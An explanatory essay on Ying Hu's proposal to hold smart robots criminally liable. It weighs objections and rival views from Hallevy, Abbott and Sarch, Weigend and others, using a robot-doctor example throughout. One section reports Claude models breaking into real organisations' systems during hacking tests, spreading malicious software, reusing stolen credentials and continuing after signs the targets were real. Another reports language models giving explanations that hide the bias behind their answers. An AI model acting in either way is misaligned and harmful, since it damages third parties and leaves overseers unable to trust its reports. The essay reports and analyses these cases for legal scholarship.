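# Ying Hu's replies to objections against holding robots criminally liable

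## What Ying Hu proposed

Robot criminal liability is the idea that a court could convict a machine of a crime, and not only the people who built or deployed it. Criminal law has so far applied to human beings and, in many countries, companies. In *Robot Criminals*, the legal scholar Ying Hu (2019) defended a limited extension to robots, arguing that a court may rightly convict a robot that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons for them. Convicting the robot would not excuse its makers, trainers or owners from any liability they bear.

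Hu is an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore who works mainly on privacy, property and technology law. She first presented the argument at the We Robot conference at Yale in 2017, developed it in a 2018 book chapter and the 2019 article, and restated it in a Cambridge handbook chapter, *Robot Criminal Liability* (2024). The test in the 2024 chapter is whether the robot can "form, act on, and explain" its moral decisions.

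In *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited*, Hu (2018) illustrated the kind of machine she has in mind with a robot doctor whose algorithms weigh the costs and benefits of each procedure so as to do its patients the most good. One patient, John, is dying, and he and his family want resuscitation. The robot withholds it because it calculates that resuscitation offers a 0.1% chance that John lives another week, in great pain, while his death would free organs that could save at least three people. The family is furious. Can they accuse the robot of criminal negligence, or even murder? Their complaint is about the robot's choice, since nothing has malfunctioned.

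To convict someone, a prosecutor usually has to prove both the *actus reus* and the *mens rea*. The *actus reus* is the conduct element of the crime, meaning what the accused did or, as in John's case, failed to do. The *mens rea* is the mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake is not guilty of theft, because they performed the conduct without the mental element. The same separation can occur when a robot is involved. In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, Calo described a shopping bot that buys random items online, one of which turns out to be illegal where it arrives. The recipient may lack mens rea even if she programmed the bot herself. An essay from the University of Cambridge discusses a similar real case, in which a bot made by artists bought ecstasy pills.

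Unlike an order to pay damages, a conviction also publicly condemns what the convicted party did as wrong. Legal theorists call this condemnation censure, and most of Hu's case depends on it.

### Three conditions for a smart robot

Hu's proposal covers only what she calls smart robots. A smart robot has algorithms that can make nontrivial moral decisions, it can communicate those decisions to humans, and it has permission to act on its environment without immediate human supervision.

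Hu defines a moral decision as a choice between courses of action that ordinary members of society might judge right or wrong. A robot's moral algorithm is the part of its software that makes such choices. Engineers could write every moral rule in advance, but the robot would then be unable to learn new rules or to decide when it is uncertain what is right. They could instead write a few general rules and add examples of how to apply them, so that the robot learns principles it can apply to new cases. Or they could let the robot learn by trial and error, with a score for good outcomes. Hu does not insist on any one method. She requires a moral algorithm because censure must be directed at a choice, and a lawnmower that cuts someone's foot has not made one.

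Communication means more than announcing a result. The robot has to convey which alternatives it had and how much weight it gave to each. In John's case that record makes all the difference, since without it a court would see only a machine that stood still beside a dying man, and could not tell a moral choice from a flat battery. (Whether the reasons a robot gives are the ones that moved it is a separate problem.)

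The supervision condition excludes cases where a human has made the decision. If a surgeon confirms every cut before the robot makes it, a court would naturally examine the surgeon's judgment.

A robot could satisfy all three conditions without being aware of itself or feeling anything about John or its own conviction. Hu accepts this. She relies on a functional account of agency, in which whether something is an agent depends on how it forms and acts on reasons, not on what it is made of or whether it feels. In the abstract of the 2019 article, she concedes that treating such robots as moral agents, beings that can be responsible for doing right or wrong, looks much more plausible on a "less human-centric account" of moral agency. Readers who think blame makes sense only for creatures that can feel it will therefore disagree with her before reaching the rest of her argument.

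Hu wrote in 2019 that existing robots clearly failed the conditions. Judging by what one maker publishes, the AI agents of 2026, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, come much closer. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They ask Claude to weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm is, and whether the person at risk consented. By design, this meets the condition on moral decisions, though they warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the text. Claude can also explain its choices in ordinary language. Askell and colleagues want its visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but they allow that its reports about itself may be inaccurate, so the condition on communication is the most open to doubt.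 On the condition concerning supervision, some businesses run Claude in automated pipelines with no human user. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that the longest sessions of its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to raise concerns or decline a task before it takes any drastic step alone, which restrains the agent but does not provide human supervision. They also call Claude's moral status deeply uncertain, but a court could apply Hu's conditions without settling that question.

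### A criminal code for robots

A court that condemns a robot needs a standard to judge it by. Hu proposes a separate criminal code for robots and gives two reasons for not simply applying the human one.

Hu suggests that society may have grounds to hold smart robots to a higher standard than humans. English and American law generally punish a failure to act only where the accused had a legal duty to act, as a doctor has towards a patient. A stranger who watches someone drown usually commits no crime. Hu would let courts convict a robot under the code for failing to help even where it had no such duty. This would be a smaller change in France and Germany, where it is already an offence for anyone to ignore a person in danger. The stricter rule has some merit, because the fear and panic of a human bystander are poor excuses for a machine. But criminal lawyers also hold that courts should punish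 only in proportion to blame. Hu therefore has to show that the same inaction is more blameworthy in a robot than in a human, not just that a stricter rule would be useful.

Her other reason is that robots can do things humans physically cannot, and so may raise moral questions that no human has had to face. Driving is a plausible example. A driver who swerves in the last half-second before a crash has hardly made a choice, and the law treats the swerve as a reaction. In the same half-second, a driverless car might compare several possible collisions and select one. Criminal courts have rarely had to decide which one it should select.

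The code would let society decide the minimum moral standards for its robots, a decision that otherwise falls to engineers. It would also give robot manufacturers and trainers a definite goal. Hu defines a robot manufacturer as anyone who helps create the robot's algorithms, and a robot trainer as anyone whose teaching, feedback or writings shape the moral norms it learns, whether or not that person knows it. Manufacturers and trainers who carelessly failed to ensure that a robot followed the code could face charges themselves.

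Hu's two aims for the code are hard to achieve together. If robots will face choices that no human has foreseen, legislators cannot write specific rules for them, and it is hard to call a trainer careless for not preventing what nobody expected. Hu does not explain how the code would deal with such cases. The code would work best when robots face moral questions that humans have already considered, as in John's case. A legislature could forbid robots to withhold treatment against a patient's wishes for the benefit of other people, and the robot doctor would then break the rule even if its calculations were correct.

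### Why convict a robot at all

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, had argued nine years earlier, and more briefly, that machines could be convicted. He set out three models of liability. Under "perpetration via another", the machine is a mere instrument, and the law treats what it did as the act of the programmer or user behind it. The "natural probable consequence" model applies when someone designs a system to commit one offence and it commits a different or further one, for which the designer is liable as well. Under "direct liability", the machine itself is guilty if it meets the conduct and mental elements of the offence.

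For Hallevy, fulfilling those elements is enough. In later work he gives the example of a medical system that learns from past cases to diagnose disease. It misreads some symptoms and gets one diagnosis wrong, and the patient receives the wrong treatment and dies. On Hallevy's analysis, the system has met the requirements of negligent homicide. Hu's robot doctor, by contrast, understood the medical facts and made a choice that many people would find abhorrent. A program that only matches symptoms to diseases makes no moral decisions, so it would not meet Hu's conditions for criminal liability.

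Hu objects that Hallevy does not describe in enough detail which robots he means or explain why anyone should use criminal law against them. She says he seems to assume that, because the law already convicts corporations, extending it to robots needs little justification. This criticism seems fair, since a machine could meet the definition of an offence without its conviction doing any good. Hu argues that convicting robots would do good in at least two ways. She also claims a practical benefit, that charging the robot can help investigators find the humans at fault.

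Censure is the first of these goods. A conviction publicly expresses the community's view that what happened was a wrong, and Hu thinks this matters most when there is no human to condemn. Suppose the people who built and taught the robot doctor took every reasonable care, and nobody could have predicted its decision about John. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine has caused serious harm and no human is sufficiently at fault to take the blame. If the law can condemn only humans, it has to treat John's death as something like an accident, although his family doesn't see it that way.

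A sceptic could reply that a public inquiry can also declare that something terrible happened and must not happen again. Hu therefore needs the stronger claim that the robot itself committed the wrong, which would make a verdict against it accurate as well as consoling. Her three conditions are meant to support that claim, and most of the objections are about whether they do.

The second good is relief for victims. Hu argues that labelling the robot a criminal can ease their emotional harm. This is partly a prediction about psychology, and it assumes that people blame robots. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, provided early evidence that they do. In the experiment, 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. The session ended with a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize, which Robovie scored wrongly, refusing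 the student the money. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 65% attributed some degree of moral accountability to the robot. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

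That is 26 people out of 40. With a sample this small, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths. The harm was the loss of $20, which is much less serious than a death in hospital. Kahn and colleagues measured blame, but Hu's argument also depends on a verdict against the robot making its victims feel better.

The Robovie experiment raises a further problem for Hu. The robot the students blamed was not making moral decisions on its own, because human operators controlled it from another room, as Time reported. So people's readiness to blame a robot seems to depend on how it talks and behaves towards them, much more than on whether it has a moral algorithm. If victims' relief were reason enough for a conviction, it would justify convicting any sufficiently lifelike machine, including many that fail Hu's test. Relief can strengthen the case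 for a conviction that is deserved on other grounds, but it cannot show that the robot deserved one, so Hu's argument has to rest mostly on censure.

### The six objections

Hu answers five objections to convicting smart robots, the first five below. The sixth comes up afterwards, in her separate discussion of punishment.

1. Robot liability is redundant, because the law can punish the humans responsible for what the robot did.
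2. Robots cannot act in the sense that criminal law requires, because they have no mental states and so cannot intend anything.
3. Robots cannot do moral wrong, because they do not understand that what they are doing is wrong.
4. Robots are not autonomous, because their moral principles come from manufacturers and trainers.
5. Making robots legal persons is harmful, because it encourages people to think of machines as human.
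6. Courts cannot punish robots, because punishment has to be unpleasant and nothing is unpleasant to a robot.

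## Whether liability for the people behind the robot is enough

Someone who accepts that robots make real moral decisions can still object that convicting them is redundant. Criminal law already applies to the people who design, teach, sell and switch on robots. A programmer who builds a robot to kill is guilty of murder, and one who carelessly releases a dangerous robot may be guilty of negligent homicide. Humans also fear prison and can change their behavior to avoid it. If a prosecutor can already charge whoever could have prevented the harm, a separate case against the robot would take up court time and achieve nothing.

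Hu replies that the people behind the robot, when they are guilty, are usually guilty of a different wrong from the robot's, and that in some cases no human is guilty enough to convict.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A manufacturer or trainer who did not want the harm would typically be guilty of negligently or recklessly failing to stop the robot from causing it. Suppose the company that built John's robot doctor never tested how it weighs a dying patient against people waiting for organs. A court that convicts the company condemns it for failing to test the robot properly, but nobody at the company decided that John should die. On Hu's view, the robot's decision that he should die was a separate wrong, which the company's conviction does not condemn.

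When both parties are human, the law often treats causing harm and failing to prevent it as separate wrongs. If a nurse poisons a patient and the hospital had ignored warnings about her, a court may convict both. The nurse's conviction is not redundant, because she is clearly responsible for what she does. But if a badly kept dog bites a child, only the owner has done wrong, even though the dog caused the injury directly. The distinction between acts and omissions therefore supports Hu's reply only if a smart robot is more like the nurse than the dog, which depends on her answers to the other objections.

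The distinction is also irrelevant where a human used the robot on purpose. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a hacker who uses AI to steal from bank accounts. Existing fraud and computer-crime laws cover the theft, and punishing the software would add nothing. Abbott and Sarch think people are behind almost all AI crimes in a similar way. If the hacker's program unexpectedly shuts down an electrical grid, a legislature could make the hacker liable for that too, much as the felony murder rule makes a burglar liable when a startled householder dies of a heart attack.

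### When no human is sufficiently at fault

Hu's stronger argument concerns harm for which no human is guilty, which could happen because of how smart robots are made. A manufacturer may supply only a general learning algorithm, which a hospital then trains on its own records. The robot may later meet a situation so unlike its training that no reasonable tester would have thought of it. The trainers may also be numerous, scattered and unaware of their role, because Hu's definition includes anyone whose writings shape a robot's norms. A nurse who once described a difficult death on an online forum could be one of ten thousand trainers of John's robot, and it would be absurd to charge her with failing to supervise it. Trainers who know their role have less of an excuse, but they still have a good defence if they took reasonable care to teach the robot sensible principles and it drew a conclusion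 nobody expected.

In her abstract, Hu says only that perhaps no human is "sufficiently at fault", which is easier to show than that no one was at fault at all. Abbott and Sarch describe a case in which several people each make a careless error too slight to be worth criminalising, and the errors together cause serious harm. They also imagine two expert programmers whose separate contributions to a driverless car interact so that it deliberately hits people in striped shirts. If neither could reasonably have foreseen this, neither has committed a crime. Abbott and Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crime" for cases like these, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it and no identifiable person acted culpably.

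One of Hu's examples is a real case, which Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988. An admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London had been marking down women and applicants with non-European names. A member of staff had written it to reproduce the decisions of the school's human selectors, and it reproduced their prejudice too. In Hu's terms, the selectors were unwitting trainers. The case shows how bias can enter a system without anyone deliberately putting it there, but it is a poor example of harm without human fault. The selectors had discriminated, the school relied on the program for years, and the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination.

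Philosophers had been discussing the responsibility gap for fifteen years before Hu's article. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning while they operate. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that a manufacturer cannot control what such a machine will learn. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, found none of these satisfactory, and concluded that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war. In 2016, John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious wrong want someone to be punished, and that a "retribution gap" opens when neither the robot nor any human is a suitable target. He warned that the public might then scapegoat an innocent person.

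Some evidence suggests that people would accept the robot as a target for punishment. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability* (2024), cites research in which a fairly large share of the public supported punishing robots, although many of them knew that doing so would not achieve the normal purposes of punishment. But the gap alone does not favour Hu's solution over Sparrow's, which is to keep machines out of situations where the gap could arise. For example, a hospital could forbid its robots to decide who gets resuscitation.

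Corporate law gives Hu a precedent for a conviction when no individual is guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to add together what all the employees knew, so the bank could be guilty even if no single employee knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them. Hu also uses the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty enough.

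These precedents are awkward for Hu because in both cases many people shared the fault, and the obvious remedy was to convict the company. Britain passed a law in 2007 that makes such convictions easier. Unlike a ferry, a smart robot makes decisions, but there will usually be a company behind the robot too. Hu therefore needs cases in which even the company as a whole took proper care. Those are likely to be much rarer than cases in which nobody can tell which employee made the mistake.

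### How far negligence reaches

How rare such cases are depends on what counts as proper care. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that manufacturers cannot excuse themselves by saying that a self-teaching robot is unpredictable. A zoo manager who lets out a tiger that then kills people cannot plead that tigers are wild animals, because he knew that and had a duty to keep the cage shut for that very reason. Someone who releases a robot knowing that it will draw its own conclusions can also foresee that it may hurt people, even if they cannot foresee how. German law adds duties after the sale. A producer must follow accident reports, warn customers and, if necessary, recall the product, and can be guilty of negligent homicide for failing to do so.

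Taken literally, the tiger argument would close the responsibility gap completely, since anyone can foresee that a learning machine might do some harm. It would also drive most such machines off the market. Gless and colleagues recognise this and do not take the argument that far. They note that 3,377 people died in traffic accidents on German roads in 2014, mostly through human failure, and that driverless cars might reduce that number. They therefore suggest that a manufacturer who tests and monitors its cars with the best available knowledge has done enough, with stricter standards for less useful robots such as toys. On this view, if a car still learns something dangerous and injures someone, that person is the victim of a risk that society has accepted, and no one in particular has wronged them.

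So Gless and colleagues find much the same gap in liability as Hu, but they prefer not to fill it. This seems reasonable when a car misreads a shadow, but it would be much harder to tell John's family that society had accepted the risk of a robot deciding to sacrifice him to save other people.

It is hard to blame trainers for what nobody foresaw. This weakens Hu's robot code, but it supports her argument that liability for humans is not enough, because sometimes no human can be held liable.

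### Closing the gap without convicting the robot

Abbott and Sarch agree that existing law leaves a gap. Their main example is a shopping program that buys class materials for new students at Harvard. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects and orders radioactive material to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care. Nobody intended the deaths or could have foreseen them, and nobody was committing another crime that a court could base liability for the deaths on.

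Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI could deter people and express condemnation without breaking the basic principles of criminal law, though unlike Hu, they do not claim that AI is morally responsible. But they conclude that the drawbacks outweigh these benefits. Courts would need a new way to decide what a machine intended or knew. Legislatures would have to make AI systems legal persons, which might then gradually acquire rights, as corporations have.

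Abbott and Sarch prefer smaller changes. A new law could make it a crime to use AI maliciously or recklessly, or to fail to test and monitor it responsibly. It could also designate a "Responsible Person" for every AI system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify the developer. This person would have legal duties to supervise the system and could be guilty of criminal negligence for failing to meet them. For most harm, though, Abbott and Sarch would rely on civil liability, which compensates victims without declaring anyone a criminal.

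Convicting the Responsible Person would not give Hu everything she wants. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge that the conviction would be for that person's own conduct, not for what the AI did. This is the same distinction Hu draws between acts and omissions. If the Responsible Person had carried out every duty, a court could convict only under strict liability, which requires no fault, and Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about that. The disagreement is about how much a public condemnation is worth once the victims have been compensated. Abbott and Sarch do not think it justifies such large changes to criminal law, particularly since they knew of no prominent Hard AI Crime when they wrote in 2019.

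Weigend would instead convict the company that uses the robot. He thinks it makes no sense to punish today's robots, which cannot connect a penalty with anything they did. But he warns that if companies are liable for their employees but not their robots, they might escape liability by replacing the employees with robots. Under his proposal, a company would be liable if it controlled the robot, benefited from its work and was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising it. The prosecutor would not have to identify the employee who made the mistake. Swiss law already does something similar for ordinary offences. Gless and colleagues explain that a Swiss court can fine a company up to five million francs if its poor organisation makes it impossible to trace an offence to an individual.

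Weigend's proposal would handle a case like the ferry disaster better than Hu's does, because it condemns the organisation that was actually careless. Weigend accepts that it would not cover a company that took every precaution, because he thinks strict criminal liability would discourage companies from developing useful robots. Legislators have likewise focused on companies, and the frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois since 2025 place their duties on the developers of the models.

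### Using the robot's trial to find guilty humans

Hu also answers the charge of redundancy on practical grounds, arguing that prosecuting the robot may help investigators find the humans at fault. If people would lose their robot when it is convicted, those who did nothing wrong have a reason to tell the police who was at fault. They also have a reason to watch one another beforehand and install safeguards. Hu compares this with frankpledge, a medieval English system that put men into groups of about ten and fined the whole group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime.

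Frankpledge is hard to defend as a model because it worked by threatening innocent people. The threat of losing a robot could also easily discourage people from cooperating with investigators. Weigend observes that when a defective product kills someone, the companies involved are unlikely to give the police much help. Employees who stood to lose a valuable robot might work together to protect it, and a guilty engineer would be glad to see the robot take the blame. Fining the company would give its staff the same reasons to be careful without requiring a court to decide whether a robot can be a criminal.

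### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

These arguments can be tested on recent incidents involving existing AI systems, although Hu does not do this herself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

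Human failings are easy to find. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Anthropic also suspects that flawed training contributed. Some training tasks could reward a model for cheating, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about those tasks.

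But the harm also depended on how the models behaved. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The same mistake by the testers can lead to different conduct,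 depending on the model.

Hu's distinction between acts and omissions fits these events well. The people who ran the tests failed to keep them closed, and no human chose to attack the organisations. Hacking offences generally require someone to enter a system knowingly or intentionally without permission, so carelessly setting up a test would probably not make anyone guilty of the intrusion itself.

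It is much less clear that no human was sufficiently at fault. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A legislature could make it an offence to test dangerous models without checking that the environment is isolated, and Abbott and Sarch recommend duties of this kind. Tracing the models' own failings to a person would be harder. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, even though it had built the model and held the records. That supports Hu's view that investigators will sometimes be unable to attribute a robot's choice to any particular trainer.

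The incidents give less support to her argument about investigations. No prosecutor could charge Claude, yet Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, notified the affected parties and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its records and staff. Anthropic began searching after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. Her argument may be stronger for a company determined to hide such an incident.

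## Whether a robot can act intentionally and know that it does wrong

Hu's claim that the robot commits a wrong of its own assumes that robots can commit wrongs. According to two of the objections, they cannot, either because they never really act or because they cannot know that they do wrong. If either objection is right, a robot cannot have the mens rea that most serious crimes require.

### Actions and mere happenings

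Criminal law deals with things people do, such as Adam punching someone in the face, and not with things that merely happen, such as raindrops landing on that person's face. Hu therefore needs a way to tell whether a robot's movements are more like the punch or the rain.

Hu discusses a test from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an event is a person's action if the person did it intentionally under at least one true description of it. Suppose Adam tries to ring a colleague, presses the wrong key and reaches a stranger's extension. He did not intend to call the stranger, but he intentionally pressed the keys, and this called the stranger, so the wrong call was his action. If somebody had shoved him against the telephone, the call would not have been intentional under any description, so he would not have acted.

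The difficulty for robots is the requirement to act intentionally. On Davidson's account, people act intentionally when they act for a reason, which combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Adam's desire to speak to his colleague and his belief that a number is hers together cause him to dial it. Something with no beliefs or desires could not act intentionally. If such a robot's arm struck a nurse, the blow would not be intentional, however complicated the robot's software.

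One of the two main reasons for thinking that robots have no beliefs or desires is dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. On this view, a robot would have no mind because engineers assemble it entirely from physical parts. Only a minority of philosophers are dualists, and the view is of little use to a court because dualists still have to explain why a brain made of ordinary matter comes with a mind and a computer does not.

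The philosopher John Searle gave the other reason. He accepted that minds are part of the physical world, but he held that brains produce beliefs and desires through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that a computer does not acquire them by running the right program. He called this view biological naturalism. In 1980 he argued for it with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person looks up the symbols and passes back the ones the book prescribes. The answers convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand the symbols it handles either, because it also only follows rules for handling them.

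Some critics answered that a program might understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the person in the room more symbols to look up. On his view, John's robot doctor could print a flawless account of why John should die without having any belief about John.

### Hu's answer from corporate law

Hu replies with a theory by the philosopher Peter French, who argued in the 1970s and 1980s that companies can act intentionally. Every company has what French called an internal decision structure, which sets out who decides what and which decisions count as the company's own. In one of his examples, the executives of an oil company vote on whether to join a cartel. Each may have private motives, but if they follow the procedure and their decision to join fits the company's policies, the company joins for a reason of its own, and therefore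 intentionally.

Hu argues that the moral algorithms of a smart robot play the same part. They contain goals and policies that the robot's trainers supplied, and turn these into decisions. In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, she concludes that whatever the robot does under its moral algorithms is "an act done for the robot's own reasons". The robot doctor withheld resuscitation because its algorithms ranked that option highest, so on this account the withholding was intentional.

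This answers part of Searle's position. Courts in many countries convict companies of crimes that involve intention, so the law there does not require an offender to have a brain of its own. But this does not answer the Chinese room argument. The people in a company understand what they are voting on, whereas nothing inside a robot understands anything, if Searle is right. He could therefore accept French's account of companies and still deny that robots act. He also allowed that people often speak of machines as if they had beliefs, as when someone says that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold, and he could say that Hu has described another case of this. Her reply will satisfy only readers who already accept a functional account of agency.

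One critic of French's theory, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, has argued for decades that companies are not morally responsible for anything, because people do everything that a company does. In his view, calling a company guilty is just a short way of saying that some of the people in it are guilty. If he is right, Hu cannot use corporate guilt to explain a robot's guilt, especially when no people are guilty of what the robot did.

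More recently, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argued that the comparison fails even if companies do have intentions. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can do it, the toddler in his arms shoots the rival dead with a gun the child thinks is a toy. The boss intended to bring about this death, but he did not commit the murder, because his intention did not cause the shot. Bhargava and Velasquez think theories of corporate guilt have the same gap. A company may have a bad intention, but its employees carry out the act, and nobody has properly explained how the company's intention causes them to do it.

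A robot has no employees, and Bhargava and Velasquez point out that an AI agent does not consist of its programmers or act through them, so this problem does not arise for it. They suggest that it may be easier to argue directly that AI agents are responsible than to argue from the responsibility of companies, though they leave open whether the direct argument would succeed. This helps Hu more than it hurts her. She could stop relying on French and say that the moral algorithm weighs the options and then moves the robot's arm, with nobody in between. But she would lose the legal precedent and would have to defend the functional account on its own merits.

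The precedent of corporate liability may give Hu little support. Weigend describes corporate guilt as a legal trick. Everyone knows that a company cannot form an intent, but treating it as though it could gives its managers a strong incentive to select, train and supervise their staff properly. A legislature could adopt the same fiction for robots if it proved useful. But Hu's case rests mostly on censure, and publicly condemning a robot for choosing to let John die is justified only if the robot really made that choice.

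### Voluntary conduct

Hu treats whether a robot acts as a question about intention. Criminal law also requires, as part of the actus reus, that the accused moved voluntarily. A driver who has an unexpected stroke and hits a cyclist normally commits no crime, even if the offence requires no intention, because he was no longer in control of his body. Hu does not discuss this requirement, although it is a separate obstacle to convicting a robot.

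The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, does not count reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary. On one account that Abbott and Sarch cite, a bodily movement is voluntary only if conscious mental representations guide it, so a robot without consciousness could never act voluntarily.

Abbott and Sarch suggest two ways around the voluntary act requirement. A legislature could drop it for robots, or it could give robots a legal duty to avoid certain harms, so that a prosecutor would only have to prove that the robot failed in its duty, not that it moved voluntarily. The second suggestion suits John's case, since the robot doctor is accused of standing still. But Abbott and Sarch have in mind offences that require no mental element, and they warn that convicting machines without requiring fault could dilute the condemnation that a conviction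 expresses. Hu would then lose more than she gained. She would do better to define voluntariness functionally too, so that a movement would be voluntary if the moral algorithm selected it but not if a short circuit caused it.

### Whether a robot's stated reasons are its real ones

Under Davidson's test, the reason must cause the act, and the Mafia boss example leads to the same requirement. Hu's communication condition is meant to let a court find out the robot's reason. Researchers have tested how accurately language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, explain their own answers.

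In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped only the genders. If the explanations had been accurate, the model would still have favoured the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, and still never mentioned gender.

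Matton and colleagues turned this into a general method. They change one feature of a question at a time, measure how much the model's answers shift, and compare the result with how often its explanations cite that feature. On medical questions, they found cases where models gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers. A robot doctor that did this would give John's family a clear but wrong explanation of his death.

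The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer ones write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which could make their reasons easier to check. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), that reasoning is a faithful record only if the question influences the answer solely through it. In the studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, models frequently took their answer from a hint in the question without mentioning the hint, and they often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. But the reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task well. A robot doctor working out survival odds and the needs of several patients might depend on its written reasoning much more than GPT-3.5 did when it picked a nurse.

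Inaccurate explanations do not prove that a model has no reasons. GPT-3.5 responded to gender quite consistently but gave a false account of doing so. People also explain their choices inaccurately. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then said they had chosen it for its quality. Criminal courts can cope with such mistakes because they infer intention from conduct as well as from what the accused tells them. Inaccurate explanations are still a problem for Hu because censure has to be directed at the right choice. A court that believed the robot doctor's account might condemn it for sacrificing John to save three other people, when John's age had tipped the decision.

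### The tiger and the insanity defence

The second objection is that even if a robot can act, it does nothing morally wrong because it does not know that its actions are wrong. A tiger that kills someone does terrible harm, but hardly anyone would say that it has done something morally wrong, because it does not know that killing people is wrong.

The law makes a similar allowance for some humans. In 1843, Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed Edward Drummond, the British prime minister's private secretary, under the delusion that the government was persecuting him. After a jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity, the House of Lords asked senior judges to state the law. Under the resulting M'Naghten rule, an accused person has a defence if a disease of the mind left them with such a defect of reason that they did not know what they were doing, or did not know that it was wrong. Someone who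 kills a man believing him to be a wild animal, for example, does not know what they are doing. According to the objection, a robot might know what it was doing but could never know that it was wrong.

Hu replies that the people who train a smart robot know their community's moral norms, and that the robot's moral algorithms apply what those people taught it. She concludes that the robot belongs to the moral community and that the community can judge it by those norms. The tiger differs from the robot because nobody has taught it any norms and it could not apply them.

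This moves too quickly from the trainers' knowledge to the robot's. A guide dog's trainers know the rules of the road, but the dog only learns to stop at the kerb, so it can behave as a norm requires without knowing the norm. A smart robot, however, can also apply a norm to a case that its trainers never showed it, and report what it weighed on each side. Teachers rely on much the same evidence when they judge whether a student has understood a rule. If the robot doctor could recognise an unfamiliar way of overriding a patient's wishes, and explain why an emergency might justify an exception, it would be hard to keep comparing it to a tiger.

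Criminal law does not always require deep understanding either. In the English case of *R v Windle* (1952), a mentally ill man had given his wife a fatal overdose of aspirin and told the police he supposed he would hang for it. The appeal court held that he had no insanity defence, because he knew his act was against the law. A robot that could report what its criminal code forbids would easily pass that test. The Model Penal Code sets a higher standard, the capacity to "appreciate" that the conduct is wrong. But American and English courts generally convict psychopaths, who know the rules and feel little about breaking them. These precedents support Hu better than her own argument about trainers does.

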